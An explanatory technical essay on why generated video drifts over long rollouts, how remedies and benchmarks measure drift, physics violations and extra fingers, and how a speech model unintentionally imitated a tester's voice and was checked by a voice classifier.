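Some long videos go wrong even though every frame still looks good. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give an example from Oasis, a model that generates a Minecraft-like game as the user plays. When the user looks up at the sky and back down, part of a stone wall has become a shoreline. The frames of sky contained no information about the wall, so the model made up new scenery. The researchers call this the memory bottleneck and distinguish it from error accumulation, in which the later frames themselves look worse.

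Their analysis puts a bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between real and generated videos, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Each generation step contributes four terms. The noise initialization error arises because generation starts from pure noise, whereas even the noisiest training example keeps a trace of the original video. The score estimation error comes from the network's imperfect predictions of how to remove noise, and the discretization error from removing it in a limited number of steps. Models that generate a whole clip at once have these three errors too. Only models that work in pieces have the memory bottleneck, which is the conditional mutual information

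I(output; past | input)

This is how much the forgotten past would still reveal about the right output to someone who already knew everything in the model's context.

Suppose a wall is red in half of all games and blue in the other half, and the context shows only sky. The past determines the colour, but the context contains no information about it, so the term equals ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that picks the colour at random has exactly this KL divergence, even if each of its frames is perfect. If the context still shows a corner of the wall, the term is zero.

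For a short clip taken from late in a video, the bound has no memory term. It adds up the other three errors once for every step so far, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. This is only an upper limit, and a matching lower bound is left to future work. In measurements of four existing systems, the Fréchet video distance, a statistical distance from real video, rose as the clips came from later in the rollout.

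The memory bottleneck has a proven lower bound on error. The bound uses three yes-or-no variables, which stand for the past, the input and the output. A learner gets examples of the past with the input, and of the input with the output, but never of all three together. A model with a short window is in the same position, because no training example shows it the wall both before and after the sky. For every learning method, there is some distribution with mutual information of at most s on which, with a probability of at least one half, the method's KL divergence from the truth is at least s²/2. For s = 0.69, that is 0.24. The bound doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more short clips doesn't lower it.

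The theorem makes forgetting unavoidable only for models with such a restricted view. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove that showing the network more of the past reduces the term. They tested this in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes, and in Minecraft, with models that generated 16 frames at a time. In DMLab, a model had to reproduce features of an earlier scene, such as the wall colour or a picture on the wall. The table gives its success rate by how many frames ago the scene had appeared.

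| Past frames in context | 0–16 frames ago | 16–48 frames ago | 48–112 frames ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| 48 | 44% | 32% | 0% |
| 112 | 48% | 28% | 23% |

The models recalled almost nothing from outside their context, and within it they succeeded only about half the time at best. These figures are for the best design, which places the old frames in front of the new ones. A design that fed in the old frames through cross-attention, a common way to supply extra information to a network, never succeeded.

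With better memory, the picture deteriorated faster. The researchers compressed 48 past frames into memories of different sizes and measured the deterioration with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares pixels with the true video and is higher for a closer match. The losses in the table are the drops in PSNR between the first 16 generated frames and frames 48 to 64.

| Memory size, in frames | Scenes recalled in DMLab | PSNR loss in DMLab | PSNR loss in Minecraft |
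|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 31% | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 36% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 48 | 37% | 3.8 | 6.0 |

This is probably because a memory that keeps more of the old frames also keeps more of their flaws. Four settings in two games are weak evidence for a general rule, but the direction is the same in both games. Developers who lengthen a model's memory should therefore check whether drift gets worse.

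### Why short clips cannot certify a long rollout

*LongForcing* defines when drift begins. Choose a detector that examines the video up to chunk t and returns a score gₜ between 0 and 1, and choose a threshold γ. The first drift time is the first chunk at which the score passes the threshold:

τ = min{t ≥ 1 : gₜ > γ}

Because drift is gradual, τ depends on the choice of detector and threshold. Even with both fixed, a short test misses rollouts that drift after it ends. Suppose 4 percent of a model's rollouts drift within five seconds and 40 percent within a minute. A five-second test can find only the 4 percent. Running it on ten thousand more clips would make the estimate of that 4 percent more precise but give no information about the 36 percent that drift later.

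Checking every short window of a long generated video would catch blur and odd colours that appear late, but it could miss errors that span several windows. *LongForcing* proves that, for any window length shorter than the whole video, two models can produce exactly the same distribution of content in every window yet have no complete video in common.

For example, a video might have three chunks. In the first, a coin lies on a table, showing heads or tails with equal probability. In the second, a cup hides the coin, and a hand either turns the coin over or leaves it alone, again with equal probability. In the third, the cup is gone. Model A always shows the correct side of the coin in this last chunk, and model B always shows the wrong one.

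| Start | Hidden coin | Model A ends with | Model B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Left alone | Heads | Tails |
| Heads | Turned over | Tails | Heads |
| Tails | Left alone | Tails | Heads |
| Tails | Turned over | Heads | Tails |

Someone who watches only the first two chunks, or only the last two, sees the same four combinations equally often from both models. For example, a viewer who hasn't seen the starting side sees "left alone, then heads" as often as "left alone, then tails". Only a viewer of all three chunks can tell that one model is always right and the other always wrong. A model whose context holds only two chunks would have to guess, so it would be right half the time, yet it would also pass tests that check only the first two or last two chunks.

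So a good score on short clips doesn't guarantee that a long rollout will hold up. Tests need to run as long as the intended use, and some need to compare moments that are far apart. The proof shows that such pairs of models are possible, not that they are common. But *LongForcing* also compares two versions of a real model, one trained with supervision over 81 frames and the other over 321. On VBench, a standard set of quality scores, the 81-frame version scored 84.4 on five-second clips and the 321-frame version scored 84.6. After 59 seconds, their drift scores were 67.5 and 31.9 respectively, on a scale to 100 where lower is better. The drift score combines an automatic estimate of human preference with signs of damage such as excess saturation. In blind comparisons that also included interactive scenes, viewers preferred models with longer supervision in 72 percent of judgments and those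 with shorter supervision in 16 percent.

### What each remedy changes

*LongForcing* divides drift into two rates, how often good video becomes degraded and how often degraded video recovers. Suppose a good rollout becomes degraded with probability 0.02 at each chunk and never recovers. After seven chunks (about five seconds), 13 percent of rollouts are degraded, and after 67 chunks (about 50 seconds), 74 percent are. If degraded rollouts instead recover with probability 0.08 at each chunk, the figures are 10 and 20 percent, so recovery makes little difference in a short clip but a large difference in a longer video.

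Adding noise to the training histories worked for the music model CAM but has been less successful in video. Po and colleagues used a baseline trained this way. In its 50-second videos, imaging quality in the first fifth was 7.3 points above the average for the whole video. When they also added noise to the history during generation, the gap grew to 12.3 points. Random noise prepares a model poorly for drifted histories if they push it in a consistent direction.

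Self Forcing (Xun Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on its own rollouts. Ordinary training can't do this because it needs a correct continuation for each history, and no real video continues from a flawed generated frame. As Liu, Hu and colleagues explain in *Rolling Forcing* (2025), Self Forcing instead uses two other networks, one that has learned what real video looks like and one that tracks what the model currently produces. The difference between their predictions shows how to make the whole generated clip more realistic, so no correct continuation is needed. But the training rollouts last only a few seconds, and severe errors still accumulate beyond that length. Po and colleagues also found that motion faded until the later frames were nearly static.

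BAgger creates the missing continuations by playing videos backwards. The model starts from real frames and generates the rest, which gradually degrades. In reverse, the video begins with degraded frames and ends with real ones, so it demonstrates a recovery. The prompt changes to match, for example to "a reversed video of a person walking". This is DAgger with time reversal in place of the expert. Each round adds 27,000 reversed rollouts to a collection that began with 55,000 real clips, then trains the model again. The first round over-corrected, which left colours washed out and raised the gap in imaging quality from 7.3 to 11.8 points. After three rounds, the gap was 3.6 points. The method assumes that a reversed video is still plausible, which is more reasonable for a person walking than for a glass shattering.

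Rolling Forcing denoises five chunks of video together, with the earliest almost clean and the last pure noise. Each pass finishes the earliest chunk and adds a new one at the end. Later chunks in this window can influence earlier ones, so the model can still correct a chunk based on what follows. Self Forcing can't revise mistakes this way because it finishes each chunk before starting the next. Rolling Forcing also keeps the first three latent frames in its context permanently, as an anchor for properties such as colour and exposure.

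In 30-second videos made with their method, Liu and colleagues found that imaging quality differed by 0.01 points between the first and last five seconds, compared with 1.66 for Self Forcing. This is presumably a difference between averages over all 200 prompts, which could be small even if some videos got better and others got worse. Still, both parts of the method clearly matter, since the difference was 4.63 without the anchor and 5.53 without the rolling window during generation. The anchor may be a drawback in interactive use, as Ouyang and colleagues warn that permanently retained frames can make a model much less responsive to camera commands.

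Clean Forcing leaves the original model frozen and trains a small corrector around it, with 0.4 percent as many parameters. Given a drifted history, the corrector learns to reproduce the velocity that the original model would have predicted from a clean one. It can learn this because drift changes the prediction in a consistent way. The clean histories can come from the original model, which doesn't drift when it generates a five-second clip in one go. Training then continues on rollouts made with the corrector active, and the whole process takes about a day on one GPU. In a test on extended clips, the basic correction removed 66 percent of the drift and the full procedure removed 73 percent.

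Wang, Shin and colleagues also compared several methods on the same 128 prompts. Drift is again the image-quality score of the first fifth of a 50-second video minus the score of the whole video.

| Method | Drift |
|---|---|
| Adapted Wan2.1 model | 11.3 |
| Same model, noise added to the history | 12.1 |
| Same model, stronger guidance from the history | 20.6 |
| Clean Forcing, no real video | 1.7 |
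| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | −0.2 |
| Self Forcing | 1.1 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 1.0 |

Making the model follow its history more closely nearly doubled the drift, as expected if the history is the cause. It also almost froze the picture. A still image can't deteriorate much, so a low drift score means little without a separate check on motion.

Human viewers saw larger differences than the drift scores reflect. Raters who compared the last ten seconds of the videos preferred Clean Forcing with 40 real clips to Self Forcing in 84 percent of judgments, although the two methods' drift scores differ by little more than a point. The raters showed no significant preference between this version of Clean Forcing and SkyReels-V2, which its developers retrained on a large scale.

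To reduce drift, *LongForcing* keeps Self Forcing-style training but uses a teacher that can evaluate about 20 seconds of video at once instead of five. Under idealized assumptions, the probability that the trained model drifts within those 20 seconds is at most the teacher's own probability plus √(L/2), where L is the KL divergence between the two models. If the teacher drifts in 5 percent of cases and L is 0.02, the bound is 15 percent. The bound doesn't extend past 20 seconds unless the model also recovers from drift often enough.

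In 60-second interactive rollouts, extending supervision from five to 20 seconds raised the share of exactly correct responses to commands from 43 to 85 percent. The overall action score first fell from 64 with five seconds of supervision to 56 with ten, then rose to 83 with 15 and 88 with 20. Text-to-video scores also dipped at ten seconds. Each supervision length had its own teacher, so the quality of the teacher may matter as well as the length.

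Like Xiang and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues plan keyframes first. They generate these widely spaced frames together for the entire video, which can last up to 32 seconds, and then fill in the gaps. The error in a filled-in frame depends on the nearest keyframes rather than all the frames before it. But their system needs the complete camera path in advance, so it suits a planned shot better than a game.

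### Sixty seconds in an interactive world

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 tests in which scripted key presses steer a camera or character through a generated scene for 10 to 60 seconds. Most earlier benchmarks for interactive models stopped at five to ten seconds. The tests cover action following, visual quality, physics and memory.

To check the actions, software estimates the camera's movement from the video and infers a command for every four frames. Strict accuracy requires this command to match the instruction exactly. Partial accuracy also gives credit if, for example, the camera moves forward as instructed but also turns right. Xu and colleagues chose this method because comparing only the overall path can hide failures. A model may fail to respond to one key press and respond too strongly to the next, leaving the camera in roughly the right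 place. They also measure visual drift over a sliding window, since comparing only the start and end would miss a video that collapses in the middle and recovers.

Memory is harder to test because the camera may not return to exactly the same spot. *MIND* (2026), an earlier benchmark, also found that world models struggle to keep a scene consistent over time. It compares frames from matching moments on the camera's way out and way back. Xu and colleagues object that this assumes perfect control, so a model can seem to have forgotten the scene when the camera has only returned slightly off course. They instead find the turning point and compare 3D reconstructions of the scene. None of the models they tested was reliable in all four areas, and memory declined most sharply as the rollouts got longer.

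*LongForcing* reports 60-second results in third-person view for six models, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It weights the scores by each model's control rate, which measures how consistently the model responds to the user. The action and visual scores are multiplied by this rate, so a model that rarely responds scores low even if its video looks good. For drift, where lower is better, the formula is 100·[1 − p(1 − d)], where p is the control rate and d is the drift, both as fractions. A model that never responds would therefore score 100, the worst possible score. The last two columns of the table show results with the weighting removed.

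| Model | Control rate | Action score | Visual score | Aesthetic drift | Action, unweighted | Drift, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyOyster | 97.0% | 84.0 | 65.6 | 20.6 | 87 | 18 |
| LongForcing | 87.9% | 76.8 | 57.9 | 31.9 | 87 | 23 |
| Genie 3 | 79.8% | 69.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 | 87 | 15 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 40.4% | 36.1 | 28.4 | 68.8 | 89 | 23 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 29.3% | 24.9 | 19.1 | 79.5 | 85 | 30 |
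| LingBot-World | 23.2% | 18.8 | 16.0 | 81.7 | 81 | 21 |

The ranking depends almost entirely on the control rate. Without it, the action scores lie between 81 and 89, and LingBot-World v2 moves from fourth place to first. Genie 3's weighted drift is about the same as the LongForcing model's, but its unweighted drift is the lowest of the six. Weighting makes sense for a product that has to respond to its user, but someone who wants to know how fast the picture deteriorates needs the unweighted figures.

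These results don't include memory or physics. Alibaba's AMAP unit contributed to both the benchmark and the LongForcing model, and HappyOyster is another Alibaba product, so a comparison by an outside group would be useful.

LongForcing also reports runs of its interactive model lasting up to 24 hours. These were qualitative stress tests, illustrated with snapshots but not scored. The paper's drift measurements stop at about one minute, by which time the interactive version trained with long supervision had a drift score of 49, compared with 65 for the version trained with short supervision. A snapshot from a later hour can show that the picture hasn't dissolved into bands of colour, but not whether the model has replaced the scenery in the meantime.

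## Impossible blends and broken physics within a single clip

Some failures appear without a long rollout. A single generated image can show a hand with six fingers, and a ball can sink through a table in the first second of a video. Some impossible objects have a fairly well understood cause. A model that learns a smooth function over a continuous space can produce outputs that lie between two valid ones. Researchers still disagree about why generated motion so often breaks physical laws.

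### The average of two good answers

Suppose a robot can pass a post on either side, and the expert in the demonstrations goes left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. A model that outputs one number, c, and trains on squared error has an expected penalty of

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1

This penalty is smallest at c = 0, so the trained model drives straight into the post. A model that always went right would never hit it, but its penalty would be 2 instead of 1. More demonstrations don't help, because c = 0 still minimizes the training penalty. Penalizing the absolute error doesn't rule out the collision either, since every value between −1 and +1 then scores equally well. In a picture, the same averaging causes blur.

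Flow matching also trains on squared error, yet it mostly avoids the average. The network sees the partly denoised output, so it averages only over the answers that still fit it. If the noise in this example follows a standard bell curve, the best guess at the final value from a mixture x at time t is

tanh(t·x / (1 − t)²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. At the start (t = 0), the guess is 0 for every x. Halfway through, x = 0.05 gives a guess of 0.10, a slight lean to the right. At t = 0.9, the same x gives 0.9998, while x = −0.05 gives −0.9998. By then a tiny difference in the mixture decides the answer, and any path still near the middle gets a strong push to one side.

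To give that push, the network has to reproduce an almost vertical step, and networks learn smooth curves much more easily than steps. If the learned curve is too shallow, the push is weaker and a few paths end between the two answers.

### Mode interpolation

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that diffusion models can generate samples that fall between modes, or clusters of likely values. Their simplest training set contained 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. When they generated 100 million numbers with the trained model, a small share fell in the gaps between clusters, where the training set had none.

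Because the researchers had designed the data, they could calculate the exact score function, which gives the direction a noisy sample should move to become more likely. The exact function changes abruptly between clusters, whereas the learned one changes gradually. None of the numbers generated with the exact function fell between clusters, which is good evidence that the smoothing caused the blends. More training data and more denoising steps both made blends rarer. After the researchers moved the third cluster farther away, from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell between it and the cluster at 2.

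A blend can also look sharp. In another experiment, each training image contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5 percent of the generated images contained two complete copies of the same shape. The blending happened in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom.

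A text model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50 percent each and still output one or the other, because no token lies halfway between them. Models that generate sound or images from codec tokens also can't blend two options within a single token choice. But several valid choices can still be invalid together, as when a text model combines the day of one event with the year of another.

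### Extra fingers

People often blame malformed hands on the training data, in which hands tend to be small and partly hidden. Aithal and colleagues tested this by training a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. The model still generated hands with missing or extra fingers. They interpret this as mode interpolation in real data, by analogy with the doubled squares. That is plausible, but they traced only the squares, not the extra fingers, to a gap between two clusters.

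Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often such errors occur. They trained a model on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. One program excluded generated images that were too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingertips in the rest. The table compares a common fast generation method with the original, slower diffusion method, which adds fresh randomness at every step. The last column gives the share of countable images that had the wrong number of fingertips.

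| Method | Steps | Wrong number of fingers | Blurred or deformed | Wrong number, countable images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25 | 13.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Fast | 100 | 14.6% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Original | 1,000 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |

With the fast method, extra steps made the pictures cleaner but seemed to produce more hands with the wrong number of fingers. Much of that increase is probably a side effect of the sorting, because hands that were too deformed to count at 25 steps became clean enough to count at 100. The error rate among countable images hardly changed. Only the original method clearly lowered that rate, and about one in nine of its clean hands still had the wrong number of fingers.

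The Fréchet inception distance, a standard quality score and the image counterpart of the Fréchet audio distance, closely tracked the share of deformed images but had no consistent relationship with the share of wrong counts. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate each hand together with its outline, wrong counts fell in one setting from 16.0 to 9.7 percent, but the Fréchet distance worsened from 23 to 32. A developer relying on that score would have chosen the model with more wrong counts.

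The denoising process can give warning of a blend. At each step, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the finished image. Aithal and colleagues found that this prediction usually settles near the end for valid images but keeps changing for blends. By discarding images whose predictions varied too much, they removed 95 percent of the images with doubled shapes and kept 95 percent of the valid ones. On about 130 images of hands that they labelled themselves, they removed 80 percent of the wrong hands and kept 81 percent of the correct ones. If 13 percent of 1,000 hands were wrong, such a filter would reduce the share of wrong hands to just under 4 percent, but it would discard more correct hands (165) than wrong ones (104).

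### How often people notice broken physics

Video models have to get physical processes right, as well as details such as the number of fingers. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,486 real videos, each chosen to show a clear physical process. Of these, 1,734 were third-person clips of events such as melting and collisions, and 752 were first-person clips of people working in kitchens. Five models generated their own version of each video from its first frame and a caption.

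Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees looked for violations of physics in generated clips and recorded the time and type of each one. Two people checked each clip independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. In one clip, a piece of ice sprayed water for no visible reason and then grew as it melted.

| Model | Third-person clips with a violation | First-person clips with a violation |
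|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Average | 83.3% | 93.5% |

In both views, breaks in continuity over time were among the most common violations. Materials also often behaved wrongly in third-person clips, while objects tended to vanish or appear from nowhere in first-person clips. Wan 2.2, the only open model tested, did worse than three of the commercial models in third-person view but best in first-person view. The researchers suggest that commercial developers may favour cinematic quality, which helps less in first-person kitchen footage.

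These percentages apply to scenes selected for their physics, and a single violation anywhere in a clip is enough to count. The judges were also trained and could replay clips in slow motion. In another study, 16 untrained viewers watched an equal mix of real clips and generated ones that researchers had already found to contain clear violations. The viewers accepted real clips as realistic more often than faulty ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points in third-person view and 48 to 62 points in first-person view, depending on the model. If they accepted 90 percent of the real third-person clips, for example, they would have accepted 53 to 65 percent of the faulty ones. Untrained viewers do notice broken physics, but far less often than 83 percent of the time.

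Ten AI models that can analyse video, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than the untrained viewers on the same task. The best margins between real and faulty clips were 19 points in third-person view and 10 in first-person view. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed about 74 percent of the faulty third-person clips and 90 percent of the first-person ones. Some models also gave the wrong reason or the wrong moment for a violation.

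### The right objects doing the wrong things

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of yes-or-no questions to distinguish a ball that falls strangely from one that never falls, which a count of faulty clips doesn't do. An AI model writes the questions from the prompt and then answers them from the video. In one prompt, two grabber tools drop a tennis ball and a block onto pillows. The first questions are whether the pillows and the ball are there, the next is whether the tool releases the ball, and the last is whether the pillow dents on impact. If one answer is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no.

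The table shows the share of yes answers for 65 prompts.

| Model | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Wan 2.1 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

All four models are much better at including the right objects than at showing the right actions. The further drop in scores from actions to physics is less certain. A missing action fails the physics questions that depend on it, and for Sora 2 the drop is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The answers of the AI model that judges the videos also matched people's answers on only about 65 percent of the physics questions. It tends to answer yes, so the true physics scores may be lower. Cosmos, which its developers built as a simulator of the physical world, scored no higher on physics than Wan 2.1.

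People's overall ratings of the videos correlated more strongly with their physics ratings (0.85) than with their object ratings (0.44).

### Which laws fail most

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) used human ratings throughout. They recruited 459 people to rate 2,000 clips from eight models on a scale from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible), and dropped about a quarter of the raters after quality checks. Each clip received separate scores for two to four of 13 physical laws. Every prompt also stated the expected outcome, for example that a ball rolling across a table reaches the edge and falls off, so a model couldn't bypass the test by generating an easier ending.

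No model averaged more than 3.3. Across models, solid-body physics was hardest, at 2.79, followed by fluids at 3.08 and optics at 3.24. Veo 3.1 and the largest Wan 2.2 model tied overall at 3.28 but had different strengths, so the overall ranking is little help in choosing a model for one kind of physics. Veo was well ahead on fluids (3.65 against 3.18), while Wan was slightly better on solid bodies.

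Ratings still depend on what people notice. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the motion itself where it can. Specialized vision models track each object and estimate its depth, size, orientation and speed, and software checks the results against physical laws. For example, tracking can catch a ball that bounces too high, which a viewer might well miss. A ball dropped from one metre should hit the floor at about 4.4 metres per second. If it leaves the floor at 5 metres per second, it has gained 28 percent more energy without any source and will rise to 1.28 metres.

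The benchmark, published in October 2026, includes newer models such as Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3. The table gives scores out of 100 for ten-second clips generated from text.

| Model | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Motion and object permanence | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
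| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |

The score for following the prompt rises by 27 points between Wan 2.1 and Seedance 2.5, but the score for mechanics rises by only five. Wan 2.2 follows prompts better than its predecessor but scores lower on mechanics. Starting from a supplied image raises Seedance's prompt score to 96.8 but leaves its mechanics score at 29.0.

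Chen and colleagues set the thresholds that turn measurements into scores by hand, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30 percent of the physics is right. Comparisons between columns are also rough, though comparisons within a column are safer. The measured scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for an AI judge that scored the same properties directly and gave full marks 74 percent of the time. Some properties, such as changes between solid and liquid, still depend on an AI judge because the software can't measure them.

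### Missing knowledge or poor rendering

These benchmarks show that generated motion breaks physical laws, but they don't show why. The model may never have learned the law, or it may have learned it and rendered the result badly. Sharper decoders and more denoising steps might fix poor rendering, but they can't make up for a law the model never learned.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on a two-dimensional simulator in which plain shapes without texture move and collide according to exact laws, such as inertia and conservation of energy. The models did perfectly on new examples from the same range as the training data, and larger models did better on new combinations of familiar elements. The models failed outside the range of the training data, and rendering is unlikely to be the cause because the shapes were so simple.

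Kang and colleagues also found that the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. When matching examples, the models gave most weight to colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape. This is roughly the wrong order for physics, because velocity determines how an object will move and colour is irrelevant. They concluded that scaling alone won't lead video models to learn fundamental physical laws.

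However, the more recent *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models trained only to predict pixels do learn to reproduce the laws it tested, to varying degrees. Claiming that such models learn only how motion looks would therefore be too strong.

Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 real clips of accidents, such as a child stumbling while running along a pavement. They cut each clip when the accident became unavoidable and had video models continue it. Without guidance, the models tended to turn the scene back into a routine one, so the child might keep running. When a second AI model predicted the accident from the same early frames and described it in the prompt, the generated endings came closer to what had really happened.

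So the early frames did contain useful evidence of the accident, and the video models could generate something closer to it when a prompt described it, but they didn't use that evidence to generate the accident without the description. This may be partly due to a learned bias toward common events, since most people who run along a pavement don't fall. But the guided result is weak evidence of what the video model itself has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem with a falling apple, which may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene or just because the prompt mentions the fall.

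Models can still get the physics wrong even when the prompt describes the outcome. Every prompt in PhyGround does this, and the best models averaged only 3.28 out of 5. A prompt can specify that a ball falls off a table, but it seldom specifies how fast the ball accelerates or where it lands.

Two other methods test a model's knowledge of physics without judging the videos it generates. *LikePhys* (2025) uses pairs of simulated videos that differ only in whether they obey a physical law, and checks which one the model rates as more likely. For example, a ball might bounce normally in one video and bounce higher than the point it fell from in the other. If a model consistently rated the valid video as more likely but still generated impossible bounces, it would have some knowledge that its output doesn't reflect. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) examines the internal activity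 of Wan 2.1 and two other models as they process simulated videos whose physical quantities are known exactly. If an object's correct speed were present in a model's internal activity but absent from its output, the fault would lie in the later stages of generation.

The evidence so far best supports the view that video models learn how things usually move well enough to reproduce some physical laws in familiar situations, but that nothing in their training forces them to follow those laws elsewhere. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the models capture regularities that go along with physics but aren't strictly constrained by physical laws. If this is right, models break these laws partly because they lack knowledge and partly because of what their training rewards.

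The training objective gives physics little weight. A ball 30 pixels across covers less than 0.1 percent of a 1280 × 720 frame. If it vanishes for a moment, the squared error across the frame may be smaller than the error from slightly wrong texture on a wall. Training actually computes the error on compressed latents, but the imbalance is similar. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the objective contributes to physics errors, along with internet video that contains many cinematic cuts and few clean physical interactions.

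*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) supports this with an experiment on Open-Sora, an open video model, using simulated clips of five basic kinds of motion. Training the model to match the clips' visual features more closely made its videos look better but didn't make objects obey the laws of motion. Rewards based directly on Newton's laws improved all five kinds of motion. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model learned a general law or only five more patterns.

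Mode interpolation could also cause errors. A dropped glass either shatters or survives, and a model that blends the two outcomes might show a glass that breaks and stays whole. Many violations in the benchmarks look like this, but the experiments that established mode interpolation used numbers and still images, so we don't know what share of video errors it causes.

### Comparison with false statements in text

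Researchers call both a six-fingered hand and an invented fact a hallucination. Both seem convincing on the surface, and general measures of quality tend to miss them. When a model turns an accident back into a routine scene, the error is especially close to an invented fact, since the result is plausible but didn't happen. Nobody can detect that error from the clip alone, just as nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932.

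Unlike a false statement, a physical violation is visible in the clip itself, so a viewer needs no reference to see that ice shouldn't grow as it melts. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as an output with practically no chance of occurring in the real data. Most false statements don't meet that definition, because a sentence like "The bridge opened in 1931" is ordinary even when it's false, and would be true of some other bridge.

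The causes also seem to differ. Fu and colleagues cite a proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a well-calibrated language model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must get certain kinds of facts wrong at some minimum rate. These are arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch, which follow no pattern a model could learn. In the hand experiment, the number of fingers followed a simple pattern, with five in all 5,050 training images, but the model still got it wrong in more than a tenth of its output.

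A video model has to give every pixel a colour, so it shows a definite outcome even when its input leaves the outcome open, whereas a text model can respond with "I don't know".

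## Stray sounds and changing voices in generated speech

During testing in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice much like the tester's. GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT's turn-based Advanced Voice Mode, takes in and produces both text and sound. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), includes a recording of this and describes such imitation as rare and unintentional.

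OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible user messages, such as a cough or hands-free speech in a noisy car. Spoken turns are also cut short or garbled more often than typed ones. The system card doesn't explain why the voice changed.

### Why a model might copy the user

The most likely explanation is inferred from how these models work. The model continues a recording that contains both its own voice and the user's, and either could come next. Training teaches it to answer in its own voice once the user has finished, but a cough or a burst of road noise is little evidence of that, so the model may continue the user's side instead. Text models sometimes make the same mistake and write the user's next message.

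Some voice-cloning systems rely on a speech model's tendency to continue in the voice that begins its output, even without an instruction to imitate it. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of cloning a voice with the same text-to-speech model. In one, the user supplies a recording as an example to copy. In the other, the software places the recording at the start of the model's output, and the model continues from there. The second method matched the speaker more closely for both versions of the model, in English and in Chinese.

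There is also evidence that faulty context can leak into the output. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested a mode of Qwen3-TTS that continues from a reference recording and its transcript. They replaced one word of the transcript with an unrelated word and left the recording unchanged. The unrelated word was audible in 7 percent of the new utterances, almost always near the beginning. The experiment involved one speaker and no conversation, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

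A transcript of the "No!" clip would include the odd outburst but not the change of voice. OpenAI scored most of GPT-4o's spoken output as text and acknowledged that text doesn't capture background noises, sound effects or a wrong voice.

### The voice check and its false alarms

In response, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on ideal answers in a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a classifier, a separate model that checks during generation whether the voice matches the chosen preset. If it doesn't, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

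| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. In OpenAI's tests, four of every 100 alarms were false in English, and five of every 100 were false in other languages.

A precision of 0.96 means that about 4 percent of the alarms are false. Estimating how many conversations the system wrongly cuts off also requires knowing how common real deviations were in the test. Suppose the test contained 1,000 conversations with a wrong voice and 1,000 normal ones. With a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96, the classifier would raise 1,000 correct alarms and about 42 false ones, or one for 4.2 percent of the normal conversations. If the voice goes wrong in only one of every 1,000 real conversations, the same classifier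 would raise 1,000 correct alarms and about 42,000 false ones per million conversations. But if OpenAI measured the precision on ordinary traffic with that same rate of deviations, there would be only about 42 false alarms per million.

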